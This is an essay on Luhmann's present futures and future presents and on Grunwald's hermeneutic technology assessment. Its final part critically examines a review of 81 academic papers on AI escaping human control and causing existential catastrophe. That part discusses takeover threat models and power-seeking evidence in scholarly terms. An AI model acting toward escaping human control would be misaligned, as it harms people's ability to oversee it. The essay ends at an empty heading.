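# Luhmann's present futures and future presents in critiques of AI forecasting

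## Luhmann's distinction between the present future and future presents

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) distinguished between present futures and future presents. A present future (*gegenwärtige Zukunft*) is a picture of the future that people have at a given time, and there are usually several competing present futures at once. A future present (*zukünftige Gegenwart*) is a present that will arrive later, whatever anyone now expects of it. In 2020, for example, people's ideas of what 2030 would be like were present futures, while the year 2030 itself was a future present.

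Luhmann's distinction between the present future and future presents is used in technology assessment, which studies the possible consequences of technology to advise parliaments, the public and engineers. Researchers at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, use it to read technology forecasts as evidence about the society that makes them. The philosopher Armin Grunwald developed the argument for this approach, and the institute has since applied it to AI forecasts, meaning any dated, probabilistic or scenario-based statements about what AI will be able to do or cause. How far the distinction supports this approach, and where the approach needs separate evidence, depends on exactly what Luhmann distinguished.

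For the distinction, later authors cite Luhmann's article "The Future Cannot Begin", which appeared in English in the journal *Social Research* in 1976 and became a chapter of his book *The Differentiation of Society* (1982). He returned to the subject in "Describing the Future", one of the five essays in *Observations on Modernity* (1998), which had appeared in German in 1992.

### Why the future cannot begin

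In *Impossible Synchronization*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2014) explains the idea behind the 1976 article's seemingly paradoxical title through the slogan "the future has already begun". Taken literally, the slogan makes no sense, because whatever has begun is no longer future. Esposito bases this on a claim from a 1990 essay of Luhmann's that everything that happens happens simultaneously, in the present. Past and future then exist only as views from some present, which she calls horizons. People who walk towards the horizon get no nearer to it, because it moves with them. On this account, the passing of time likewise moves the present along without ever making the future actual, and each new present has a future of its own.

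Luhmann's position allows that 1 January 2030 lies in the future and will begin at midnight like any other day, though a sceptic may cite this to dismiss the claim that the future cannot begin as a play on words. Dates are a separate matter. Modern chronology, as Esposito describes it, gives every event a place in a single series, including events about which nobody knows anything yet. Leanza (2011), in *Die Geschichte des Kommenden*, an essay on whether the future itself has a history, makes a sharper distinction. He thinks it implausible to doubt that there is a physical order of earlier, simultaneous and later, but holds that past, present and future exist only within systems that make sense of the world, such as minds and societies. The future that cannot begin is therefore the one people saw from 2020, with all its alternatives still open. If later events fall into an order that does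 not depend on observers, a dated forecast can still turn out right or wrong, which makes it harder to use the distinction against forecasting as such.

Leanza traces the idea of the horizon to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. Husserl answered that consciousness retains the notes just heard and anticipates the next ones. Luhmann applied this structure to social systems, which for him consist of communication. A message likewise refers to what came before it and to the replies it makes likely. Societies can also refer to much more distant points in time, and Leanza adds that all planning, forecasting and prevention depend on this.

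For Luhmann, a present future is primarily something that people communicate, for example in a budget or a ministry's report, which is why sociologists can study it. It may not match what the people who wrote the report privately expect. Leanza follows Luhmann in strictly separating the time of consciousness from the time of communication, while allowing that neither can vary quite independently of the other. A forecast in a company's annual report therefore shows what the company communicated, but does not establish whether its directors believed it.

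Leanza opens with a novel that shows what a forecast would have to be to escape this condition. In H. G. Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a half-asleep diplomat reads a history book from the year 2106 night after night and writes down what he remembers in the morning. Such a book would document future presents, but it exists only in fiction. Leanza instead proposes a history of anticipations, in which the historian reconstructs the present futures of a period and asks what effects they had in that time and place.

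### The open future and modern society

Luhmann's distinction requires a future that is not yet settled, so a medieval scholar would have had little use for it. Esposito writes that in the older European understanding of time, the basic contrast was between eternity and time, and the contrast between past and future was secondary. Everything is present together in God's eternity, so things to come already exist there, fully determined, though humans cannot reach them. Divination makes sense on that assumption, because the diviner is trying to glimpse a future that already exists. A prophecy may be mistaken, but it still concerns something that is there to be seen.

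Holmes and Larmore (1982), in their *Translators' Introduction* to the volume that contains the 1976 article, connect modern society's unsettled future with Luhmann's account of how its institutions work. In that account, modern society has no centre. Politics, law, the economy and science each run by their own rules, and each has procedures for changing what it has decided. A law is valid because somebody enacted it, and another enactment can undo it. A government counts as legitimate partly because it might lose the next election. People therefore take it for granted that present arrangements could be different. Holmes and Larmore write that the future always contained more possibilities than a single present could hold, but that modern people are acutely aware of having to choose among them, and that each choice rules out many others. Esposito's *Open Future* adds that an undecided future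 offers the chance to profit from, say, an early investment in a new technology, but also means that the investment can fail.

Esposito's evidence for the premodern side of this history comes largely from learned writing. Herodotus and Thucydides, for instance, coordinated the dates of two episodes only where the story required it. This is better evidence of how educated authors treated chronology than of how farmers thought about the future. A farmer deciding how much seed to keep back in case of a bad harvest presumably also reckoned with a future that could go either way. But Luhmann's distinction does not depend on the contrast between epochs. It requires only that the future be open now, a view shared by scholars well outside his own theory. Langenohl, in *The “Future Sense” and the Future of the Study of Culture*, lists him beside the economist Frank Knight and the historian Reinhart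 Koselleck among scholars for whom the future is by definition what cannot be known in the present.

Luhmann (1999) describes all knowledge as a construction that corresponds to current operations. The text, *¿Qué queda del futuro?*, is the Spanish translation of an extract that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed in January 1999, shortly after his death. He remarks that people read the future from the budgets and balance sheets of firms. He says that in technology and ecology, however, the future will differ from the present precisely because people carry on as before, and that it will come as a surprise, like the Last Judgement. This is a statement about future presents, though not a detailed one, so even Luhmann did not confine himself to describing what people currently expect.

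### Monday's forecast for Friday

Suppose that on Monday a weather service puts the chance of rain on Friday at 30 percent. On Wednesday it raises the figure to 70 percent based on newer measurements, but Friday turns out dry.

Monday's forecast of 30 percent and Wednesday's forecast of 70 percent are both present futures. Friday is a future present when seen from either day. Wednesday is also a future present when seen from Monday, and when it arrives it will have its own present future, which includes a view of Friday. Esposito describes this nesting when she writes that other presents, with their own pasts and futures, lie within the future of this one.

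The forecast moved by 40 points between Monday and Wednesday. Anyone can establish this on Wednesday evening, without waiting for Friday, and anyone with access to the service's records can also find out why it moved, perhaps because of new data, a new model or a different forecaster on duty. The comparison shows how an expectation changed, but not which forecast was better. Holmes and Larmore explain Luhmann's related distinction between cognitive and normative expectations. People treat an expectation cognitively if they alter it when reality disappoints them, and normatively if they hold on to it regardless. A weather service is supposed to treat its forecasts cognitively. If a published forecast never changes, whatever the news, one may begin to suspect that it is being used as a promise or a demand.

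The forecasts can't be compared with the outcome until Friday. A common measure for such forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. Since Friday was dry, Monday's forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 and Wednesday's scores 0.7² = 0.49. Monday's forecast did better, although the forecasters knew more on Wednesday. This is no reason to fault them, because a 70 percent chance of rain still allows for three dry days in ten. Judging the service requires a long run of its forecasts, in which rain should have fallen on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70 percent chance. Weather services have such records, but a person forecasting something that will happen once or never doesn't.

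The two comparisons can diverge in either direction. A service may repeat the same figure from Monday to Thursday and be badly wrong on Friday, or revise its figure every morning and end up close. Monday's forecast also provides information about Monday itself, which neither comparison yields directly. It reflects that day's measurements and model, and possibly the audience. A radio station that gets angry letters about ruined picnics, but none about umbrellas carried for nothing, has a motive to announce more rain than its meteorologists expect. An insider could tell whether this has happened, but someone who sees only the number could not. A long record of outcomes would at least raise the suspicion if the station kept announcing rain on days that stayed dry.

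The example also helps interpret Esposito's claim that, if the future is open, the way it appears now is "necessarily different from what will happen in the future". This is too strong if it means that the content of a forecast must be wrong. If Friday is dry, a forecaster who predicted that on Monday described the weather correctly. The claim is always true if it means only that a prediction and the weather it describes are different kinds of thing. But that difference gives no reason to distrust any particular forecast. Such a reason would have to come from the record of outcomes or from some knowledge of how the forecaster arrived at the number.

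### Decisions and shared dates

Esposito is mostly interested in cases where later presents depend on what people decide now, unlike rain, which does not depend on the weather forecast. She uses these cases to develop Luhmann's idea into an account of risk. In everyday life, she says, people can more or less ignore the difference between the present future and future presents, but it becomes a problem when they have to fix today the premises of what they will do tomorrow and know that they are doing so. An investor who puts money into a new product, for example, will have to live with that choice in a later present, when both the choice and the prospects will look different. The investor cannot see that later present but still has to allow for it. People plan with future presents, set money aside for them and try to keep options open in them, so in this sense future presents are more than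 the unknowable part of the future that forecasts leave out.

Esposito adds a problem of coordination between people, who can share a date without sharing a present future. Benedictine monks coordinated by doing the same thing at the same hour, whereas modern people do different things at the same hour and rely on the calendar to make the results fit. Her example is the introduction of the euro, which happened on the same date for everybody but presumably came too late for politics, too early for the economy, too fast for families and too slowly for the media.

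### Other uses of the two terms

Some writers use "present futures" and "future presents" differently from Luhmann and Esposito. In *What Twitter Data Tell Us about the Future?*, Landowska, Robak and Skórski (2023) collected about 1.2 million tweets that some 250 futurists posted between January 2021 and March 2023, and sorted them by topic with two language-processing methods. One method produced 15 overlapping topics, and the other produced about 100 narrower ones that could be merged into roughly 20. The topics included the future of AI.

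Landowska and colleagues define present futures as closed, concrete continuations of the past, which serve as utopian projections to arouse hope or fear. They define future presents as open futures "in the making", abstract and detached from any context. These emerge from modelling past data, and people can rank and compare them as quantities. The researchers conclude that the futurists' tweets are future presents. By Luhmann's distinction, however, every one of those tweets is a present future, because somebody wrote it between 2021 and 2023 about a later time. The topic models do not settle the matter, since they group tweets by vocabulary and meaning, and the classification into types is the researchers' interpretation. The researchers also concede that some tweets were retweets or quotations and may not express what the account's owner anticipated.

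The two usages are related, because anyone who plans has to imagine a later present in some detail and may put numbers on it, as the Monday forecaster does with Friday. Landowska and colleagues would call that calculated Friday a future present, whereas Luhmann counts it as part of Monday's present future and reserves "future present" for the actual Friday, when it rains or stays dry.

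## Armin Grunwald's argument that technology forecasts describe the present

In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald argues that people can act only in the present, so he objects to the way politicians and engineers often speak of shaping the future. One of his examples is the German energy system of 2025, which was still in the future when he wrote. Nobody could change that system directly. A government could only pass a law or fund a power line at the time and hope that the effects would last. But people use pictures of the future to guide such decisions, so Grunwald finds it more accurate to say that these pictures help shape the present. He also argues that studying them is a way to learn about the society that produces them.

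### The immanence of the present

Grunwald argues that nobody can observe the future or deduce it logically from present facts. Even though the sun has always risen, there is no contradiction in supposing that it won't rise tomorrow. He infers that researchers can investigate only the pictures of the future that people have now, such as forecasts, plans and fears. In Luhmann's terms, they can study present futures but not future presents.

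He then lists what goes into these pictures, roughly from the best founded to the least. Established knowledge comes first, for example from engineering or economics, followed by estimates based on it, for example of demographic change. Forecasters add values and usually assume that everything else will stay the same. They also take for granted, without evidence, such things as that no comet will devastate the Earth. Utopias and pure speculation come last. All of this material already exists when the forecaster writes, and the forecaster selects and combines it for some purpose, perhaps to attract research funding or to start a debate. Anyone who analyses the forecast can therefore learn what its makers knew, what they wanted and what they didn't think to question.

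Grunwald uses the term "immanence of the present" for the underlying idea that past and future exist only as seen from some present, as in Esposito's account of Luhmann. Grunwald builds on this idea in proposing hermeneutic technology assessment, which interprets pictures of the future to learn about the people who make and discuss them. Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) state in *Hermeneutic technology assessment* that this approach studies present futures and not a future present.

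Grunwald cites Luhmann's 1992 essay, not the 1976 article, for the terms "present futures" and "future presents", but his reasoning relies more on Augustine of Hippo. In the *Confessions* (397), Augustine wrote that there are three times: a present of things past, a present of things present and a present of things future. Yet Augustine supports Grunwald's argument less than he seems to. In a passage that Grunwald quotes, Augustine says that people who foresee things do not see the events themselves but perhaps their causes and signs, which already exist. For example, someone who sees dark clouds and expects rain is relying on a present sign of a future event. So on Augustine's account, people can learn something about the future from the present.

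### Three modes and a cone

In an earlier article, *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("The Hermeneutic Extension of Technology Assessment"), Grunwald (2015) makes the claim conditional. He distinguishes three modes in which thinking about the future can orient people, depending on how much they know. He illustrates them with a cone that opens from the present towards the future, where a wider cone means that more futures remain possible.

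In the prognostic mode, the cone has an angle of 0 degrees, which leaves a single future for experts to predict. Technology assessors worked this way in the field's early years but have practically given it up after a series of failures. In the scenario-based mode, the cone is open but has limits. Assessors can give reasons why some futures are possible and others hardly possible, sort the possible ones into best and worst cases, and look for a policy that would work in all of them. Grunwald suspects that this middle range is by far the largest, which would make scenarios the most important mode in practice.

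The hermeneutic mode applies when the cone opens to 180 degrees and no longer indicates a direction. Grunwald's main case is the debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, from about 2000 onward. Expectations ranged from paradise to apocalypse, and nobody had valid arguments for ruling out enough of them to build scenarios. Assessors could still ask why expectations diverged so widely and what that revealed about the people who held them.

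The modes also call on different knowledge and lead to different advice, as this table after Grunwald shows.

| Mode | Angle of the cone | Knowledge used | What assessors can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic | 0 degrees | Causal and statistical knowledge | Support for decisions, optimisation |
| Scenario-based | In between | Models, knowledge of stakeholders | Strategies that hold up in several futures |
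| Hermeneutic | 180 degrees | Associative knowledge, qualitative arguments | Self-reflection, diagnosis of the present |

Grunwald writes that futures are informative "exclusively" (*ausschließlich*) about ourselves today, but he says this only of the 180-degree case, and in the same sentence he adds the condition that prognosis and scenarios have failed. Without that condition, the claim would also apply to tomorrow's weather forecast. He does not expect the hermeneutic mode to show a ministry what to do, but he thinks it may help people conduct a democratic debate more openly and with a better idea of what they are arguing about.

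### Visions that change the present

If a vision gives no usable information about the future, one could ignore it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued for this in 2007, in a critique of what he called speculative nanoethics, in which ethicists debated remote possibilities such as overcoming death. As Grunwald presents the objection, such questions may make interesting thought experiments, but they have no practical consequences, and the people and money devoted to them could be put to better use.

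Grunwald replies that even a picture of the future with no basis in fact can change how people see a technology, whether they accept it and which research governments fund, and so what anyone will know later. His main example is the molecular assembler, a machine that the American futurist Eric Drexler described in 1986. It would take atoms from its surroundings and assemble them one at a time into any desired object, even a steak made from grass and water. Grunwald considers it proven that no such machine is feasible, but he credits the idea with considerable influence on the rise of nanotechnology as a research field, on the public debate and on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American funding programme whose slogan was "Shaping the World Atom by Atom".

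The second example is a nuclear reactor at Kalkar in Germany, a fast breeder meant to reuse nuclear material and so provide almost endless energy. It cost about seven billion Deutsche Mark. Public acceptance of nuclear power collapsed during construction, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster. Builders completed the reactor in 1987, but it never went into operation and added nothing to the German electricity supply. The vision of endless energy still led to investment, subsidies, demonstrations and a growing antinuclear movement.

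Grunwald's third example is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which pictured a world where the pesticide DDT had killed the birds. Her warning contributed to an effective ban on DDT, and the silent spring did not come. The forecast was self-affecting, meaning that it helped to bring about or prevent what it predicted. In the terms Grunwald takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, Carson's warning was a self-destroying prophecy, while a rumour that a bank is about to fail is a self-fulfilling one if it leads enough customers to withdraw their money.

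Strictly speaking, Carson's is the only clear case of the three. Drexler's vision attracted money and attention but did not lead to the assembler. The vision behind Kalkar was partly fulfilled, since it got a reactor built, but it also gave the reactor's opponents something to organise against. Carson's case also shows why such forecasts are hard to judge by their outcomes. The birds' survival doesn't prove her wrong, because people acted on her warning, nor does it prove her right, because the author of a groundless warning could make the same excuse. Judging her warning requires separate evidence of what DDT was doing to birds at the time.

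The examples answer Nordmann's charge that visions have no practical consequences, though not equally well. The money spent at Kalkar is beyond dispute. A slogan about atoms is weak evidence that Drexler's vision influenced American research policy, because the government might have funded the field without him. Grunwald also answers Nordmann by changing the subject of the inquiry. He proposes to study the people who discuss the ethics of immortality, rather than defend their discussion as a guide to anything that will happen. This leaves Nordmann's doubts about the content of the speculation unanswered.

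A vision's influence on a society doesn't show that the vision describes that society. A false alarm can empty a building without revealing anything about the hopes of the people inside. To find out what a vision meant to the people who adopted it, researchers have to study how those people received it.

### Statements about other times

Grunwald's premises support the claim that a forecast contains information about the time when it was made, but not the claim that it contains no other information. He accepts that people also make statements about the past in the present, using the documents and memories they have. Yet when he writes that the reactor at Kalkar cost about seven billion Deutsche Mark, his statement is about the reactor, not about himself. If a statement could only be about the time when it was made, he would lose his own evidence for the power of visions.

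Martin Sand (2018), a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues in *How the Future Has a Grip on Us* that hermeneutic technology assessment rests on too sceptical a foundation. Nobody can check a statement about the future against a reality that does not exist yet, but nobody can observe the past either, and people still claim to know a great deal about it. In both cases they infer from what they observe now. Sand therefore defends a "modest realism about the future". Hellmann (2019), in *How to Know the Future And How Not*, reaches a similar view from the study of international politics. On this view, knowledge is largely the same type of know-how whether it concerns the past, present or future, and it is a mistake to demand certainty of it.

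A defender of Grunwald could reply that the past has left traces and the future has not. This makes history more secure on the whole, but present causes can sometimes be as good evidence of the future as traces are of the past. Grunwald mentions forecasts of the number of pupils in ten years. The children who will be fifteen then are five now, so a statistician can count them and allow for migration and deaths. Similarly, a forecast made on Monday of rain on Friday is based on Monday's measurements but is about Friday. Grunwald mentions weather forecasts because they affect present plans, such as plans for a hike, but hikers change their plans because they believe they can learn something about tomorrow's weather from the forecast.

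Grunwald's argument has a strong reading and a conditional one. On the strong reading, forecasts never give any knowledge of future presents. Grunwald comes close to this when he writes without qualification that trend extrapolations provide none, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the five-year-olds. On the conditional reading, which is that of the 2015 article, if nobody has good reason to expect one future over another, a forecast is informative only about the present. This is much easier to defend, because a forecast made in such ignorance may come true by luck, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would, so readers can at most learn about the people behind it.

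Anyone who uses the conditional reading has to show that the condition holds, and Grunwald's favourite example raises doubts about it. If physics and chemistry rule out Drexler's assembler, as Grunwald says, then scientists could exclude at least one prominent future even in nanotechnology, and the cone was narrower than 180 degrees. Sand makes a related point when he argues that people infer the openness of the future from what they know now. Calling a field wide open is a claim about its future and needs reasons.

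Researchers may choose to study visions without treating them as predictions. *The Futures Circle*, a framework for hermeneutic technology assessment, describes this choice as common to the whole family of approaches. It is a choice of research topic and does not establish whether the visions are accurate, just as a historian who studies old maps to learn about the mapmakers has not checked whether the coastlines are wrong.

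### Whose hopes and fears

Grunwald writes that pictures of the future can teach "us" about our practices, hopes and fears, but he does not say who "us" refers to. This matters because, as Sand (2019) finds in *On "not having a future"*, technology assessment has mostly dealt with the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the Northern Hemisphere. Sand draws on the historian Patrick McCray's account of Drexler and of Gerard O'Neill, who campaigned for colonies in space. Both set up non-profit institutes that helped to raise money and promote their ideas. In August 1977, laid-off workers carried signs with slogans such as "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space" outside a Los Angeles museum where O'Neill was due to speak to about a thousand enthusiasts.

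The workers also had a present future, in which they had jobs, but technology assessors don't look for such futures because they contain no new technology. Sand does not count the visions that assessors have studied, and his argument rests on a few famous cases, including that of the AI futurist Ray Kurzweil. But he also cites a 2015 report on synthetic biology by the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, which found the general public "hardly aware" of developments in the field at that stage. If so, the visions circulating at the time can't have been good evidence of what the public hoped or feared, though they were evidence about scientists and funders, and perhaps about the journalists who wrote about the visions.

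Grunwald tells interpreters to ask who wrote a vision, with what motives and in which networks. In the 2015 article, he treats the differences between visions as a reflection of the plurality of the present. This approach guards against mistaking one author's view for a whole society's, but it leaves out people who never publish a vision. A researcher who wants to know what they expect has to ask them.

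Assessors may also add to the imbalance. According to Sand, the excitement about nanotechnology put researchers under pressure to respond, and those who preferred to ignore the speculation had to justify themselves. Every study of a famous vision draws a little more attention to it. This partly supports Nordmann, and Grunwald's reply about practical consequences doesn't refute the point, because the assessors' own attention is one of those consequences.

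These critics are not hostile to hermeneutic technology assessment, which Sand calls reasonable and thoughtful. He, Nordmann and Grunwald wrote *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper from the same field, with 20 others. Sand's *The Questions of Hermeneutic TA* (2023) concludes that the approach can suit advising policymakers, and draws up questions to ask about a vision's origins and form. It develops them from nanotechnology and from "Slaughterbots", a fictional scenario of small autonomous weapons. The dispute is about how much such interpretation can show.

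### Grunwald's position in 2026

Grunwald's most recent statement of his views is a long written interview with his Karlsruhe colleague Giovanni Frigo, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026). Grunwald, who has headed ITAS since 1999 and will retire in 2027, says that he doubted early on whether anyone could predict the consequences of technology, and that his doubts have grown. He has also come to value the openness of the future for its own sake.

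Even so, Grunwald does not adopt the strong reading. He lists knowledge about the future among the kinds that technology assessment needs, and says that judging its validity is a particular challenge for assessors. He describes the results of an assessment as chains of if/then statements. For example, an assessor might conclude that if a city bans private cars and expands its bus network, then traffic noise will fall by a certain amount. The assessor vouches for the link between the conditions and the result and has to state every condition openly, while citizens and their representatives decide which conditions to put into effect. Such a conclusion is about future presents, although it leaves open which of them will arrive.

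Grunwald also ties the choice of method to how far a technology has developed. Interpretation suits the early stages, when little is known about consequences. Scenarios become possible once applications are in sight, and more specific assessments follow when engineers are working on actual designs. For example, nobody had the data for an environmental impact assessment of nanotechnology some 20 or 25 years ago, but such assessments of nanoproducts are feasible today. A field can therefore leave the 180-degree situation, and an interpreter who assumed it in 2000 has to check whether it still holds. In 2019 Sand, following Grunwald, still counted AI among the fields where the lack of concrete artefacts and prototypes made modelling virtually impossible. Now that AI products are in everyday use, that reason no longer applies to the field as a whole, though it may still apply to systems that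 nobody has built.

Grunwald has also extended hermeneutics from visions to scenarios that researchers calculate with models, although scenarios were supposed to belong to a different mode. He had already asked in 2015 whether seemingly objective figures and diagrams might conceal matters that need interpretation. A model of energy demand, for example, contains someone's assumptions about how people will live, and readers can examine these while also using the model to think about energy demand. This extension isn't a return to the strong reading, because the interpretation adds to the scenario's account of later years and doesn't replace it.

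Frigo also asked whether AI could carry out technology assessment itself. Grunwald thinks it can only simulate the process, partly because AI involves no stakeholders and nobody can trace how it reaches its results. He also says that AI can only extend patterns in old data, since data from the future do not exist, whereas humans can think without past data or even against them. This reason fits badly with his own argument, because the immanence of the present means that human forecasters have no data from the future either. If they can still arrive at something new, the lack of future data alone doesn't show that AI can't.

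When Frigo spoke of a world "dominated by AI", Grunwald read the phrase as a statement about people. In his view, AI calculates but has no will, so it dominates only where humans hand their decisions over to it. Talk of AI taking control also hides the companies that build it for their own purposes. This hermeneutic reading of a forecast draws attention to who gains when a development appears inevitable. Whether people will lose control of AI systems is a separate question about future presents, because a company can pursue its own interests and still build something it cannot control.

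## What readings of AI forecasts as documents of the present have found

In his comment on a world "dominated by AI", Grunwald interpreted a single phrase. Some of his colleagues at ITAS have taken a similar approach to 81 academic papers about AI escaping human control. They drew on vision assessment, the institute's method for analysing and evaluating visions of technology and advising people on how to deal with them. Andreas Lösch, who has led much of the method's development, wants researchers to study what people do with a vision as well as its content. Their review consists almost entirely of reading, so it covers only part of what he proposes.

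### Following visions into practice

Vision assessment grew out of a report on nanotechnology by the office that ITAS runs for the German parliament, as Lösch recounts in *Vision Assessment sozio-epistemischer Praktiken* (2022). At first, assessors mainly examined debates, asking what meaning people gave to a technology that did not exist yet and what they took for granted in doing so.

Lösch came to think that studying the content of visions was not enough. The content doesn't show whether a vision has any influence, and a vision can shape a field even if hardly anyone believes in it. He therefore treats visions as "socio-epistemic practices", which Frey, Dobroc and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Assessment*, define as practices in which people produce knowledge relevant to a future technology and form new social arrangements, such as collaborations. The researcher follows a vision into a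 laboratory, a funding negotiation or a field trial to find out what people use it for. It may connect a present problem with an imagined solution, give people with different interests something to argue about, help them coordinate their work, or put pressure on them to join in or explain why they won't. Lösch, Heil and Schneider (2016), in *Visions As Socio-Epistemic Practices*, had already called for approaches that "transcend the usual text interpretations".

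One of Lösch's cases in the volume by Frey and colleagues is a research cluster on 3D printing, with more than 100 scientists in Karlsruhe and Heidelberg. The cluster publicly compared the technology's potential with that of Gutenberg's movable type, but this vision played little part in the laboratories. The scientists there were developing new materials, laser printing methods and scaffolds for growing cells, guided more by current needs and opportunities to collaborate. Someone who read only the cluster's website might have mistaken the way it presented itself to outsiders for what its members were working towards.

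Schneider (2023), lead author of the institute's guide to the method, divides the work into analysis, evaluation and design. Researchers first analyse the debate about a vision, the stories told in it, the people involved, and the technologies and institutions connected to the vision, and trace how these have changed over time. Besides analysing texts, they can conduct interviews and observe people at work. They then evaluate the vision by its sustainability, its compatibility with democracy, the plurality of views it allows, its plausibility and its connection to the present. In the design step, they develop alternatives, for example with citizens, or advise decision-makers. Researchers may stop after the analysis, but they must analyse a vision before evaluating it and should do both before they intervene. Schneider says the aim is neither to forecast the future nor merely to criticise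 the content of particular visions.

### The review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the AI literature for the unstated assumptions that make it seem plausible that AI could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for works in English that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that referred to uncontrollable or rogue AI.

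The search produced 233 records, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. Removing 45 duplicates left 188. The reviewers kept 110 of these after checking the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet. They asked how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, how they treat time, probability and plausibility, and which material, institutional, economic and social conditions they discuss.

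Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans. They refer to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, or to contests in chess and Go, and treat success in such tests as a step towards surpassing people. Bareis and colleagues object that doing well in a narrow test doesn't establish general ability. Many papers also connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. When making this connection, authors tend to switch from AI to AGI without defining AGI or explaining how better algorithms would give rise to consciousness.

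This criticism does not apply to every argument in the corpus. Dung, a philosopher whom the reviewers quote, thinks that a dangerous system would presumably have to outperform humans at tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking, none of which requires the system to feel anything. Other papers do not define AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for instance, start from rights such as the right to life, which a system could violate regardless of its intelligence.

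Calculated probabilities and dates are very common in these forecasts. Several papers cite a survey in which experts, on average, gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. In 2019, Turchin put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 percent. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make forecasts look objective and make their authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Some papers also describe a sudden leap to superintelligence, which suggests that people have little time left to act. The philosopher Thorstad disagrees, citing physical limits on chips and declining research productivity, and demands extraordinary evidence for such extraordinary claims.

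Hardly any paper discusses the material conditions on which AI development depends, such as chips, data, investment and politics, and most portray AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Exceptions include Thorstad and Leggett, who compares uncontrollable AI with a corporate market that already manipulates people in pursuit of profit. The reviewers call the general pattern "strategic ignorance", meaning that authors leave out whatever would complicate their projections. But a philosopher may also leave out chip factories because the paper is about something else, so showing that an omission is strategic would require evidence about the author as well as the text.

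The reviewers report these findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", without counts, so readers can't tell whether "many" means 30 papers or 60. They have published the list of papers, so someone else could count. The reviewers give "existential" and "going rogue" as examples of hyperbole, but they had searched for "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so such words were bound to turn up. One of their illustrations of the contest between humans and machines, the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, dates from 2025, after the search.

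Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. The table lists some of its questions in shortened form.

| Topic | Questions to ask of a text |
|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Do games and benchmarks justify the claims about progress? Does the author equate human and machine abilities? |
| Speculative assumptions | Does the subject change from AI to AGI? What would prove that AGI had arrived or that humans had lost control? |
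| Development over time | Does the author expect linear, exponential or contingent growth? Does the author treat the risk as calculable? |
| Material and political setting | Does the argument consider ownership, infrastructure and regulation? |
| Speakers | Do the authors or their organisations have an interest in drawing attention to AI? |

The questions about growth and proof help a reader check an argument. The question about interests may explain why someone wrote a text, but people with an interest in a claim are sometimes right. The checklist is meant for warnings, though much of it applies equally well to reassurances. Thorstad's case against explosive growth, for example, also depends on expectations about chips and research productivity.

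### "Wishful worries" and the question of plausibility

The review's reasoning closely follows Grunwald's third mode, in which the future is so open that only interpretation remains. Bareis and colleagues cite his 2015 article when they write that nobody can reduce the cone of possible AI futures to a manageable number of scenarios. They infer that these futures can "neither be proven or disproven", only judged for plausibility. They do not cite Luhmann, although they study present futures in his sense.

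They assert that the cone is this wide without showing it. Later, they advise people speculating about AI to start from robust premises, such as the conflict over chips or the concentration of infrastructure, because stronger premises make futures more plausible. But Grunwald expects scenarios to work out what is possible within known limits. If researchers can do this for AI, the third mode does not apply to the whole subject.

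In their conclusion, the reviewers write that the futures in these papers are speculative "wishful-worries" rather than plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritise. They take the term from Brock, who used it for "problems that it would be nice to have", in contrast to the agonies of the present. Calling these futures implausible is a judgement about future presents. It is compatible with the statement that nobody can disprove them, since people can reasonably call something implausible without being able to disprove it, but interpretation alone can't support the judgement.

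Vision assessment does consider such support. Lösch's guiding question in *Technology assessment of sociotechnical futures* (2017) is what visions make possible now, not whether their promises are realistic. Yet Frey and colleagues, who include Lösch and Heil, call a realistic assessment of those promises indispensable, even though it reveals nothing about a vision's influence. In Schneider's guide, assessing plausibility means asking whether there is evidence for a vision's goals and for the technical and social means of reaching them, and whether different groups find the vision plausible.

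The reviewers themselves report that the groups disagree about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, are among those who have warned of the danger. The verdict therefore has to depend on the evidence, and the reviewers present little beyond Thorstad's argument against a sustained explosion of machine intelligence. If he is right, a sudden takeover by that route becomes less likely, but people could also lose control of AI systems gradually.

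The reviewers' other criticisms concern the quality of the papers, but a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. To show that loss of control is implausible, the reviewers would have had to look for the best arguments that it is plausible and for observations of how AI systems behave, wherever these appeared. They mention Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence that AI systems might seek power, but only as one of several overviews of the literature. Such evidence has also changed since September 2024, as AI systems have become more capable.

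The verdict is also about priorities. Bareis and colleagues give the usual formula for risk, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. By this formula, an unlikely catastrophe can deserve more attention than a likely nuisance, so anyone who denies it priority needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is, or a reason not to use the formula. The reviewers' reason is that attention is limited, and that dramatic warnings draw it away from present problems such as the power of large technology companies. This is a serious argument, but it depends on whether the warnings have that effect, which the reviewers did not investigate.

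The review much better supports the more modest conclusion that these 81 papers don't give policymakers good enough reasons to put the risk first, because that conclusion is about the papers.

### Which papers, and who reads them

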